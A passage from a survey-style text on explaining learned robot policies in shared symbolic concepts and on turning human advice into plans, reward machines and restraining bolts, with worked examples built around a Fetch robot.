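With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People knew which parts of the picture mattered to the network but guessed the wrong reason. A sentence that named the next action was hardly better than chance, while a video did best. The two most successful explanations showed what the agent expected to happen later, so the content seems to have mattered more than whether it came as text or pictures. None of the four explanations used concepts as Sreedharan and colleagues do, so the study doesn't show how their method compares.

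People felt they understood the text about the next action almost as well as the videos, but their scores with the two differed by 24 percentage points. This weakens the evidence from the preference test, where people voted 19 to 1 for an explanation. The vote shows that people like the explanation, but the faster solutions in Sokoban are better evidence that it helps.

Another option is a counterfactual explanation, which shows a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently, whereas the concept-based method keeps the state and changes the action. For Fetch, it might be an image of the same scene with the arm already tucked, in which the robot drives off at once. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), counterfactual explanations have improved people's understanding in controlled studies, but researchers have applied them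 only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### Summarising a policy in logical formulas

A missing precondition explains one decision. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a local explanation, as opposed to a global one, which describes the whole model. Someone about to work next to a robot may want a more global explanation, such as the conditions under which it drives.

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that explains when a robot takes a given action. The system records what the policy does in many states and describes each state with yes-or-no concepts. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm then finds the shortest logical formula that separates the states where the robot takes the action from those where it doesn't, and a template turns the formula into a sentence.

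Suppose the concepts for Fetch are "hand tucked", "holding block" and "people near", and the policy drives in just two of the eight possible combinations:

- hand tucked, holding block, nobody near
- hand tucked, not holding block, nobody near

The two descriptions differ in only one fact, so that fact doesn't matter, and the algorithm merges them into "hand tucked and nobody near". The resulting sentence is "I drive when my hand is tucked and nobody is near." Hayes and Shah applied their system to three kinds of controller, including hand-written rules and deep reinforcement learning, so the method works whether or not people can read the policy.

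The summary describes when the robot takes an action, but not what would happen if it did something else. A visitor learns that Fetch tucks its arm before driving, but not that it would fall over if it didn't. The summary is still better for finding faults. If it were "I drive when my hand is tucked", a safety officer would see at once that the policy ignores people, without having to think of the right foil. An explanation that gives only one precondition of one failed action would never show this.

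*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) extends the approach to teams of robots in which each has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. The order of events in such teams is often unclear. If two robots put out a fire while another rescues someone elsewhere, the records don't show which came first. The method draws a diagram of the orderings that are certain and marks the rest as uncertain. It can then explain that task A must be complete before two robots start task C, and that task B may also need to be complete.

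They compared this with the Hayes and Shah method, which they applied to each robot separately before merging the results. In a rescue scenario with nine robots and seven tasks, the older method produced 54 conditions for a "when" question, while the new one produced nine certain conditions and two uncertain ones. In a study, 21 people answered significantly more questions about the robots correctly with the new explanations, and they didn't take longer. The older method wasn't designed for teams, so it was a weak baseline. Much of the gain also seems to come from including the uncertain "may" conditions, which let people predict what could happen as well as what must.

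Explanations that use "may" can be accurate but give a supervisor no useful guidance. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the robots worked so independently that the method found 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones. The software also has to choose the relevant concepts beforehand, using knowledge of the domain, because the time needed to find the shortest formula can grow exponentially with the number of concepts.

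### Asking the agent what it can do

A person who is new to a system may not know which question to ask. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) therefore presents a way to list an agent's capabilities as symbolic actions with preconditions and effects. In its example, a game based on The Legend of Zelda, the hero Link has to defeat the monster Ganon, take a key and escape through a door. The agent acts through keystrokes, which tell a person very little about its abilities.

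In the first of its two stages, the algorithm gives the agent random tasks and describes each state the agent passes through in the person's vocabulary. It skips the many keystrokes that don't change this description. Each change in the description becomes a candidate capability, such as the change from "Ganon alive, Link next to Ganon" to "Ganon not alive".

A few recordings can't show which of the facts that were true beforehand were necessary. In the second stage, the algorithm takes two versions of a capability that differ in one fact and looks for a test for which they predict different results. For example, one version requires Ganon to be alive for Link to defeat him, while the other requires him to be dead already. The algorithm puts the agent in a state with a living Ganon and asks it to reach a state without him. The agent succeeds, so the second version is wrong. The algorithm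 repeats this for every fact in every capability.

This kind of experiment would have helped with the skull. Random walks rarely reach the states that distinguish one explanation from another, whereas Verma and colleagues construct them on purpose. Their method requires a simulator that can start from any state and an agent that accepts goals, and both may be missing for the policy that controls Fetch.

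They prove that each capability works from every state that fits its description, provided that the actions involve no chance, the vocabulary can express the capabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other state with the same description. The last condition makes some gaps in the vocabulary harmless. The Zelda vocabulary has no word for the direction Link is facing, although he can strike Ganon only when facing him. This doesn't matter, because Link can always turn round first. A missing word for the weight of Fetch's block would matter, because the robot can't make a heavy block light. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023) extends the approach to agents whose actions can have more than one outcome.

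The 2021 algorithm worked on four games, and the number of tests it needed grew with the size of the game's grid. The agents either searched for solutions or followed hand-written policies, so the experiments didn't include a learned network. In a study with 84 usable responses, 43 people read descriptions of six capabilities and 41 read descriptions of the keystrokes. Both groups then had to choose the sequence that would take the game from one picture to another. The group with capabilities was faster on all five questions and got more answers right, but its task was also easier, since a sequence of capabilities is much shorter than the keystrokes that carry it out. The result shows that people reason more easily with larger steps, which are a large part of what a symbolic vocabulary provides.

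### Replacing the network with a tree or a program

A more radical approach, called distillation, copies the policy into a form people can read. This is usually a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For Fetch, the first question might be "Is the hand tucked?", and a "no" would lead to the action "tuck".

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers ran a network for 1,000 episodes and recorded 100,000 pairs of a situation and the action the network chose. They then trained a decision tree with a fixed maximum depth to match the network's action on as many pairs as possible. They measured fidelity as the share of 20,000 further pairs on which the tree chose the same action as the network.

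Each tree had about 1,800 questions in total when limited to 15 in a row, and about 4,200 when limited to 20. Someone checking a single decision in the smaller tree has to follow at most 15 questions, but nobody can keep 1,800 in mind to judge the policy as a whole. The researchers also counted how often the questions used each quantity, and the most frequent was the distance to the nearest target, at 18%. These counts give a rough idea of what the policy depends on, but not of how it uses those quantities. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) starts from the same kind of copy and removes branches step by step to make the tree easier to read.

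Distillation needs a vocabulary as much as the other methods do. These trees were readable because the network took 50 measurements as input, and people had names for the most important ones. A tree copied from a network that takes camera images would test the brightness of single pixels, unless classifiers first turned the images into concepts.

High fidelity in individual situations also doesn't guarantee agreement over a whole task. If a tree agrees with the network in 99% of situations and disagreements are independent, the two have only a 37% chance of agreeing on every step of a 100-step task. After the first disagreement, the tree may reach situations the network never met, where their agreement was not measured. Unlike the other methods, a tree can avoid this problem by controlling the robot in place of the network, which makes the tree both the policy and its explanation. The robot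 may then perform worse than it would under the network, because the tree can lose some performance in copying it.

Programs are another option, since a short loop or rule can replace many branches of a tree. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses AI to search for readable programs that reproduce how people and AI systems answer hundreds of difficult reasoning problems. The programs suggested that both people and AI systems do something like satisficing, which means settling for a good enough answer. The method covers answers to puzzles and has not yet been shown to work for policies that act over many steps.

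## Where do the shared symbols come from, and what if they are not enough?

Nearly every method for explaining a learned policy relies on a list of concepts that someone has already drawn up and linked to the system's data. An explanation can go wrong if a link is faulty or a concept is missing.

### Asking people for concepts

The simplest way to collect concepts is to ask people who have tried the task. Sreedharan and colleagues did this for their two variants of Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. Graduate students played the game in a browser and then described the facts they thought mattered for either the four pushes or the four ordinary moves. Six students came up with 25 distinct concepts for one variant, and seven came up with 38 for the other.

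| Variant | Asked about pushes | Asked about moves | Distinct concepts | Concepts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing costs less with a switch on | 4 people | 2 people | 25 | 18 |
| Pushing costs more from pink cells | 6 people | 1 person | 38 | 32 |

The researchers merged descriptions in these lists that meant the same thing, left out answers that described a strategy instead of a state, and removed four concepts they couldn't interpret. They then wrote a script for each concept to find examples of it in the game, and kept the concepts that came up often enough to train a classifier. Many of the remaining concepts still described nearly the same thing.

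The lists included "switch on" and "on a pink cell", the two facts that the explanations later needed, but both facts are visible on the screen of a small game with one box. For larger tasks, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest extracting concepts from documents, or building a database for each field so that many systems and users share the effort. Carrie Cai and colleagues built such a database for medicine.

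### Letting machines propose the concepts

A machine can also create its own concepts. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) describes a system that learns a planning model from images. The system represents each situation as a string of ones and zeros, learns which bits each action requires and changes, and searches for the shortest sequence of actions from the starting string to the goal string. The bits play the same role as the facts in the Fetch table but have no names.

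People could try to name a bit by looking at the images in which it is 1, but the bit may not match any concept they have. In the Fetch task, one bit that means "hand tucked and torso lowered" could replace two facts. The tuck action would turn it on, the move action would require it, and the plans would be the same. But a newcomer who asks why the robot can't just crouch needs separate facts about the arm and the torso. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore want concepts to come from human vocabulary.

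Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, learned from human writing and can propose concepts that already have names. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), such a model receives a recording of a task and proposes facts that could help a planner. The software then keeps the subset that lets the planner find plans similar to successful examples with the least computation. This rule can discard facts that a person needs for an explanation. For Fetch, it could discard "crouched", because tuck always lowers the torso and the plan is the same without that fact. The system could then not explain to a technician why the plan has no crouch step.

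*TANDEM* (2026) uses a vision-language model to name facts and check them. When a robot needs help with a step, the model writes a new action that a person carries out by remote control, plus any facts needed to describe it. If the person has to open a box, the new fact is IsOpen(x), with the definition "x is open". The model uses this definition, which people can also read, to determine from the camera image whether the box is open.

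### Connecting a word to what the system perceives

Kambhampati and colleagues warn that any learned grounding will contain errors, and an error can eliminate the right explanation. When a classifier overlooked the true precondition, Sreedharan and colleagues' search sometimes ended with an empty list. An empty list is also the sign that the vocabulary lacks a concept, so a classifier error can be mistaken for a missing concept.

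Their probabilistic version of the search makes such errors less harmful. Let p be the probability that a concept is a precondition, q the share of states in which it holds, and e the classifier's error rate, assumed to be the same in both directions. If the action works and the classifier reports the concept absent, the probability becomes

p′ = p × e / (p × e + (1 − p) × (q × e + (1 − q) × (1 − e)))

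With e = 0.01 and q = 0.2, a single false report lowers the probability from 0.83 to 0.06. This is still above the cutoff of 0.01, and three more successes with the concept present raise it to 0.87.

The Sokoban classifiers were more than 99% accurate, but this figure measures agreement with the researchers' scripts. If a script did not match what a student meant, the classifier would have learned the same error and still scored just as high.

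Using vision-language models avoids training a classifier for every concept, but they make more mistakes in realistic scenes. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using them. Either the model answers yes-or-no questions about the facts and a classical planner makes the plan, or the model chooses the actions itself. The household tasks used a simulated Fetch robot. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over five open models.

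| Tasks | Model checks facts for a planner | Model chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 46% | 9% |
| Household | 5% | 34% |

The stronger models almost never made mistakes about whether one block was on top of another or to its left. In the household scenes, even the strongest were right less than 90% of the time about "next to", "open" and "reachable". One household task can require up to 120 such answers. If each were 99% accurate and the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 120 right would be about 30%. At 90% accuracy, it would be about three in a million. The system can recover from some errors because it checks the facts again and replans when something unexpected happens. But if it wrongly reports that a precondition is missing, the planner may find no route to the goal. If it wrongly reports that a precondition holds, the robot may repeatedly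 attempt an impossible action.

GPT-5.2, a commercial model from late 2025, showed the same pattern, although newer models may do better. The models that chose household actions themselves didn't necessarily perceive the scene more accurately. When Merler and colleagues gave one model blank images, it solved 24% of the household tasks, the same share as with the real images. It probably relied on its text input and general knowledge of homes. A system can therefore produce a working plan without perceiving the facts that an explanation would cite.

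Other researchers have the model write out the whole task in a formal planning language. *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (2025) tested five such methods and found that they worked better than having the model plan directly, but the models still left out too much that they should have included.

An accurate classifier can also mislead if the listener uses the word differently. Suppose engineers trained Fetch's concept "people near" on scenes with someone within one metre, while a visitor takes it to mean anyone in the room. The explanation "I drive when nobody is near" is true by the engineers' definition, but the visitor will wrongly expect Fetch to drive only when the room is empty. Model reconciliation can't detect the difference because both models contain the same rule in the same words. Kambhampati and colleagues use the term "vocabulary reconciliation"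 for the wider task of correcting such mismatches, adding concepts and teaching them.

One way to find a mismatch is to ask the person to label some scenes and compare the answers with the classifier's. If the two disagree in 5% of scenes, 20 random scenes have a 64% chance of including at least one disagreement, and 59 scenes have a 95% chance. Testing borderline cases, such as a person standing two metres away, would reveal a mismatch sooner.

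### When a word is missing

The search for a cost rule can also reveal a gap in the vocabulary, when even the full vocabulary can't account for the foil's higher cost. Both this check and the empty list fail to reveal the gap if a concept in the vocabulary happens to occur alongside the missing one.

Suppose Fetch has a status light that turns green whenever its arm is tucked, and the vocabulary includes "light green" but nothing about the arm. The robot can't drive with its arm out, so the light is green every time driving works, and the software infers that driving requires a green light. If the light is green in 20% of all states, five successes raise the software's confidence from 0.5 to 0.9997. The formula covers only two cases, that the light is a precondition or that it is green by coincidence. It omits the possibility that the light accompanies a real precondition the vocabulary has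 no symbol for. Someone who believed the explanation might rewire the light and expect the robot to drive. An experiment that changes only the light would reveal the mistake.

Kambhampati and colleagues consider the problem especially difficult when a system uses symbols to interpret a demonstration. For example, a person might steer Fetch around a wet patch that happens to be next to a window. A system without a word for "wet" could learn to avoid windows instead. They suggest that the system should always remain somewhat uncertain about its interpretation.

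Once the software detects a gap, it can ask the user for more concepts. Sreedharan and colleagues expect some of the answers to be irrelevant, so they propose first highlighting the important parts of the image and then testing whether a suggested concept resolves the question. A new concept also needs grounding, which can require many labels if the concept is rare. If it holds in 1% of states, a user would have to label about 10,000 random states to find 100 examples of it.

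Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, reduce this work by asking how the new concept relates to a known one. In their small game, modelled on Minecraft, an agent has to deliver a ladder. It can build one from planks or repair a broken one from a storage area. The user wants it to stay out of the storage area, but the system has no such concept. It learns the concept like this:

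1. The user explains that the agent has to be in the storage area to pick up the broken ladder, which is a concept the system knows.
2. The agent acts at random until it picks up the broken ladder. The state just before must be an example of the new concept.
3. From such examples, the agent takes a few random steps to find more, since nearby states are probably also in the storage area. For counterexamples, it picks random states, most of which lie outside.
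4. The user labels these states until there are 100 examples and 200 counterexamples, and the software trains a classifier on them.

This took 303 labels, so almost every answer was useful. After retraining with a penalty for entering the storage area, the agent delivered the ladder on all ten maps without entering it. When the closest known concept was "has ladder", the link was less direct, because the agent could also have used planks. The system then needed 381 labels, and the user had to mark the relevant part of 15 images.

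The user in these tests was a program that never made a mistake. At five seconds per label, a real person would need about 25 minutes to teach one concept and would have to understand the game well enough to provide the link. Soni and colleagues point out that the system keeps the concept for later users. A vision-language model working from a written definition, as in *TANDEM*, could do much of the labelling, but it would introduce the errors that Merler and colleagues measured.

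### When the machine has the concept and people don't

In the storage example, the person knows the concept and the system has to learn it. A person may instead have to learn a concept from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, first tested how much of the human vocabulary its network contained. They trained probes, simple formulas that predict a concept from the network's activity, on up to 100,000 positions per concept. The concepts included "the player is in check" and parts of the scoring formula of Stockfish, a conventional chess program.

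The probes could recover many human concepts, at least in part, and most of these appeared after about 32,000 of the million training steps. But the match didn't always improve as AlphaZero grew stronger. The network's activity predicted Stockfish's measure of threats better at first, then worse. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it to choose moves.

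Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that it had considered. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activity at the same step of a worse one. They searched for the list of weights v with the smallest total size such that

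v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

The weights select a few features of the network's activity that are stronger throughout the preferred line. To check that a concept was teachable, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and tested that version on new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games described them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games did, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

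The researchers taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters. Each grandmaster solved chess puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

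All four grandmasters improved. They did better on eight of the concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the group was tiny and the solutions may have prompted the players to look for surprising moves. With the computer student, they could separate learning the concept from other effects by training another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and that copy learned much less. The grandmasters had no such comparison group, so it is unclear how much they learned about the particular concepts.

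One puzzle shows how hard these concepts are to put into words. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later come out ahead with a queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but the researchers admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with another example of the same concept. They measured how the concept relates to known ones and found a link to "space", meaning the room White's pieces have to move. They taught the grandmasters entirely by example and never named any of the concepts. A player who learned a concept this way might find AlphaZero's move, but would still have no word to use when asking about it.

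## How can a planner take advice given in symbols?

When a person and a planner have words in common, the person can use them to tell the planner what to do as well as to ask it questions. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people could improve just by telling it about its surroundings and what they wanted from it. The program would store these statements in a formal language and deduce what to do. In McCarthy's example, someone is at a desk at home, has a car there and wants to get to the airport, and the program should deduce that they can walk to the car and drive. The people giving advice would need to know almost nothing about how the program worked.

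In a progress report from MIT, McCarthy and Minsky describe the Advice Taker as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. The imperative "Go round by the corridor" settles one trip, but a planner can use the declarative "The lab door is locked" on later trips too, including ones the speaker never thought about.

### Four things that advice can change

Suppose Fetch is in an office and has to bring a parcel from the post room. The way through the lab takes two moves in each direction, and the way round by the corridor takes four. Each move costs 1, and the robot picks up the parcel as it arrives at the post room and hands it over as it arrives at the office. The cheapest plan goes through the lab both ways and costs 4. A person could give several kinds of advice:

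| Advice | What it changes |
|---|---|
| "The corridor is blocked." | The facts or actions in the model |
| "Take the parcel to reception instead." | The goal |
| "Never enter the lab." | A constraint on the whole course of action |
| "Keep out of the lab if you can." | A preference among plans |

The software can edit a symbolic model for each of these and plan again. "Never enter the lab" isn't a goal in the usual sense, because a goal covers only the final state, and the robot could drive through the lab on its way to the office. But the extra fact that Krarup and colleagues used to forbid an action works here too, if every move into the lab deletes it. The best remaining plan uses the corridor and costs 8.

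The planner treats a preference as an added cost. If every entry into the lab costs an extra 1, the plan through the lab costs 6 and is still the best. The robot switches to the corridor only when the extra cost is above 2 per entry. So if someone wants a ban but gives a preference, the robot may still go through the lab.

A person can also edit the finished plan by hand, though this doesn't change the model behind it. If the system has no concept of a lab, it first has to learn one, as in the storage area example.

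### Tracking progress with a reward machine

A learned policy has no table of actions to edit, so its designers have to turn the advice into reward. The agent tries actions during training and comes to favour those that lead to more reward. For the parcel, the reward can't depend only on the robot's position, because reaching the office should earn something only if the robot has already been to the post room.

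Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, solve this with a small automaton, a device with a few states and rules for moving between them. Each state stands for a stage of the task. For "fetch the parcel but never enter the lab", the machine has two working states and two final ones:

| Current state | What happens | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parcel yet | Robot enters the lab | Failed | 0 |
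| No parcel yet | Robot reaches the post room | Has parcel | 0 |
| Has parcel | Robot enters the lab | Failed | 0 |
| Has parcel | Robot reaches the office | Delivered | 1 |

If none of these things happens, the machine stays in its current state and pays nothing. During training, it works like this:

1. The robot takes an action.
2. A labelling function reports which symbols now hold, such as "in the lab" or "at the office". This is the same grounding that explanations need, with the same risk of errors.
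3. The machine looks up the matching row, changes state and pays the reward.
4. The robot chooses its next action from its own observations and the machine's state. If s is what the robot observes and u is the machine's state, the policy has the form π(a | s, u).

The agent can learn faster because it has access to the machine's rules. Suppose it returns to the office before it has found the parcel. An ordinary learning algorithm would record only that this move earned nothing. But the agent can use the rules to calculate what the same move would have earned in every other state of the machine. In the state "has parcel", it would have earned 1, so the agent learns the way to the office before it ever finds the post room. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these extra examples counterfactual experiences, and prove that a standard learning algorithm for small tasks still converges to the best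 policy when it uses them.

A different method learns a separate policy for each step, such as "get the parcel" and "go to the office", and another policy that chooses between them. This is often faster at first, but each policy ignores what comes afterwards. If there were two post rooms, the robot would collect the parcel from the nearer one, even if that one was much further from the office.

In all the experiments, both methods beat an ordinary algorithm that received only the machine's current state. In one task, a simulated cheetah-like robot had to run back and forth between two points. Agents with counterfactual experiences completed nine laps on average, and agents with separate policies completed about six. The ordinary algorithm was no better than random even after 30 million steps. When the robot only had to run to a distant point and got its reward at the end, separate policies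 did best, because there was little to learn from imagining the other stages. Both methods take more computing time per step than the ordinary algorithm.

A third method pays the agent small extra rewards along the way, and it has an awkward side effect. The software gives each machine state a number Φ and replaces each reward r by

r + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the method sets Φ to −0.9 for "no parcel yet", −1 for "has parcel" and 0 for both final states. Each step without the parcel then earns an extra reward of 0.09, while driving into the lab earns 0.9. The best policy doesn't change, because the extra rewards add up to the same discounted total, 0.9, for every complete course of action. But an agent that hasn't yet found the parcel gets its largest extra reward so far for breaking the rule.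 The extra rewards helped in simple grid worlds but not in tasks with continuous movement.

Turning "never" into a reward also weakens it. Suppose a shortcut past the lab door cuts the trip from eight moves to six, but the floor is slippery and the robot slides into the lab one time in ten. A reward of 1 on move n is worth 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ at the start, so the eight-move trip is worth 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. The shortcut, with a 0.9 chance of avoiding the lab, is worth 0.9 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.53. A perfectly trained robot therefore takes the shortcut and enters the lab on a tenth of its trips. A large enough penalty would change its choice, but someone has to decide how large. Reward machines also can't count without limit, so none can express "return as many boxes as you took" when the number of boxes is unlimited.

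### Adding a rule from outside

A reward machine can replace an agent's whole reward, while a restraining bolt keeps the agent's own reward and adds a rule to it. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) takes the name from the devices that limit what droids can do in Star Wars. The agent and the bolt may come from different people and observe different things. For example, a delivery company could train Fetch to carry parcels, and a building manager could add the rule about the lab. Fetch doesn't need to be able to recognize a lab, as long as the bolt's sensors can.

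The manager writes the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In this notation, □ means "always", ◇ means "at some point", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The rule for the lab is

□¬lab ∧ ◇done

In words, the robot is never in the lab, and the episode comes to an end. From here the process is automatic:

1. Software converts the formula into an automaton. For this rule, it has three states: "no violation so far", "violated" and "satisfied".
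2. After every action, the bolt's sensors report whether the robot is in the lab and whether the episode is over, and the automaton updates its state.
3. The bolt passes the automaton's state to the agent as an extra observation. When the automaton reaches "satisfied", the bolt also pays the agent a reward.
4. The agent learns as usual from its own reward plus the bolt's.

The "done" part matters because the bolt gives a reward whenever the formula holds for the events so far. The formula □¬lab alone holds at every step until the robot enters the lab, so the robot could keep collecting rewards by standing in the corridor.

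De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an ordinary learning algorithm can find the best policy for the combined reward, even though the agent never observes what the bolt's sensors detect. But the bolt's reward has to be large enough to change the agent's route. Suppose the company's reward for a delivery is 1. At the start, a delivery is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 through the lab and 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 by the corridor. The corridor is the better route only if the bolt adds more than about 0.52 to the delivery reward, so the manager needs to know roughly how large the company's reward is.

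In one of their examples, a simulated robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It earns a reward for each delivery, but it can't recognise people or remember whom it has served. The bolt adds the rules that everyone gets exactly one drink and one snack and that minors get no alcohol. With two guests, the robot learned to follow these rules after about a minute of simulation. In another example, the same bolt made two different agents, one that could shoot and one that could only bounce the ball, clear the bricks in the video game Breakout from left to right. The researchers chose the training time for each problem so that the agent always found a policy that followed the rules. The examples therefore show that agents can learn such rules, but not how often they fail to learn them.

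The researchers say that a restraining bolt doesn't guarantee that the agent obeys during or after training. The rule may be impossible for the agent to follow, or breaking it may bring more reward. Proving that a trained policy keeps the rule would require a model of how the agent's actions affect what the bolt's sensors detect. For Fetch, this would be something like the symbolic model that the learned policy lacked. With such a model, a planner could also enforce the rule directly, as in the corridor plan with a cost of 8.

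Writing such rules takes practice. The rule for visiting the cells of one colour in a children's board game is three lines long in logic, and people who can't write it depend on software to translate their sentences into symbols.

### Feedback that names what matters

Reward machines and restraining bolts require someone to state a complete rule. People often can only judge the behavior they see and say what their judgment depends on. A driving instructor may not know the ideal steering angle, but can tell a learner that braking was right because of the stop sign.

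Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called EXPAND that takes this kind of advice. The person watches a recording of the agent, marks actions as good or bad and indicates the objects that matter. Object-detection software locates these objects, so the person doesn't have to outline them in every frame. EXPAND then blurs the rest of the image in several ways and trains the agent's network on the original and the blurred copies.

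Let Q(s, a) be the network's estimate of the total reward that follows from action a in state s. If the person marks a as good, training raises Q(s, a) until no other action has a higher value. If the person marks it as bad, training pushes Q(s, a) below the best alternative by a fixed margin. For a blurred copy f(s), training also aims at

Q(f(s), a) ≈ Q(s, a) for every action a

so that the parts of the image the person left out stop affecting the decision. If someone marks "drive ahead" as bad and names the lab door, Fetch should learn to react to the door and not to the poster next to it.

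The researchers compared EXPAND with agents that learned only from good and bad marks:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Pixel-Taxi (a small grid world) and Pong | Near-optimal play with 35% fewer samples |
| Enduro (a driving game) | Score above 60 after 80,000 samples, against 120,000 for one of the rivals |
| Montezuma's Revenge, first room | No better than the same network with good and bad marks alone |

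Blurring or cropping the images without the person's help didn't improve learning, so the gain came from the choice of objects. Two other ways of using the same information did worse. One of them, which trained the network to focus on the same regions as the person, failed on every task.

In these tests, a program stood in for the person and used already trained agents to judge the actions, so its feedback was probably more consistent than a person's would be. The researchers also ran a smaller test with human trainers on Enduro, with three runs per method and up to 30 minutes of training each. Trainers gave about a sixth fewer marks when they also indicated objects (an average of 2,026 instead of 2,405), but EXPAND still learned significantly better. The object detector had already highlighted the cars and lanes, so the trainers only had to deselect the irrelevant ones, and they would have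 more to correct in a less orderly scene.

### Working out what a demonstration means

Demonstrations can convey movements that people can't describe, but they leave open which features of the situation matter. *Learning from Ambiguous Demonstrations with Self-Explanation Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Zha, Guan and Kambhampati, 2024) uses a simulated Fetch arm that has to push a ring and a block into two marked regions, one blue and one yellow. A person steers the ring into the blue region on one side and the block into the yellow region on the other. The person might care about the colours or about the positions, and the arm needs to know which because the colours swap places at random between attempts.

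Their system, SERLfD, starts with a list of facts that might matter, such as "block at yellow" and "block at region 2", and a classifier for each. Let pᵢ be 1 if fact i holds and −1 if it doesn't. A network assigns each fact a weight uᵢ, and the system adds the weights up into a score for the situation:

h = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + uₙpₙ

The agent receives its normal reward plus the change in h. If "block at yellow" has a weight of 0.6 and "block at region 2" has 0.1, pushing the block into a yellow region 2 earns an extra 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. The weighting network learns by distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones. When the colours are swapped, pushing the block into region 2 fails, so the network gives more weight to the colour. The agent also receives the facts and their weights as additional observations.

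Zha and colleagues added this to two standard algorithms that learn from demonstrations, and trained them on three robot tasks with 8 to 16 demonstrations each. The agents learned more stably and reached higher scores sooner. In the easiest task, where the colours never moved, one of the algorithms did almost as well without it. Giving the agent the weights as observations helped more than adding them to the reward.

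Reading intentions this way also has a limit, because the system only corrects a misreading that causes failures. Once the block was in place, only one region was free, so the ring had to go there whatever the person had in mind. One trained agent then gave more weight to the ring's position than to its colour, which was not what the task required but made no difference to success. Similarly, if someone steered Fetch round the lab but the robot's reward depended only on delivering the parcel, entering the lab would never make an attempt fail, so the robot would not learn that the detour was deliberate.

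Robots have since become able to learn from far fewer demonstrations without symbols. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AutoSERL, which learned tasks such as plugging in a USB connector and hanging up a spoon on a real robot. It succeeded more often after the same training time than an earlier method that started with 20 demonstrations. This weakens the case for using symbols to save demonstrations. But the researchers didn't vary the layout of the tasks in these comparisons, and if the socket is always in the same place, the robot can succeed whether it has learned to look for a socket or a position. Symbols help when the situation changes and the demonstration fits several rules.

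### Rules or comparisons?

Developers can also train an agent on people's choices between pairs of recordings, as in the example of the ten yes-or-no facts. A program learns a reward that agrees with those choices. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that in theory this can work for any preference, but consider it "wildly cumbersome" for preferences that people could put into words.

Suppose a person tries to teach a robot to stay out of the lab by judging pairs of recordings, and the robot enters the lab in 2% of them. A random pair contains exactly one such recording with probability 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4%, so only about four of every 100 pairs would help teach the rule. If the recordings in those pairs also differ in speed or smoothness, the program can't tell which difference decided the person's answer. Choosing the pairs more carefully would help, but the sentence "never enter the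 lab" conveys the rule at once and also covers labs the robot hasn't visited yet.

Comparisons suit tacit knowledge, such as how to move gently around a nervous visitor. Writing a reward machine for "gently" requires first deciding which speeds and distances count, but people can judge which of two recordings is gentler in seconds, without needing any vocabulary. Many tasks call for both tacit and explicit knowledge. The owner could state the rule about the lab and use comparisons to teach the robot how to hand the parcel over.

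### When the advice rests on a mistake

People base their advice on what they believe about the agent, and those beliefs can be wrong. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of an agent that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the agent can't act after pressing either one. The supervisor wants the safe state but has mixed up the switches, so they reward the agent for pressing the wrong one. The agent maximizes its reward and ends up in the unsafe state.

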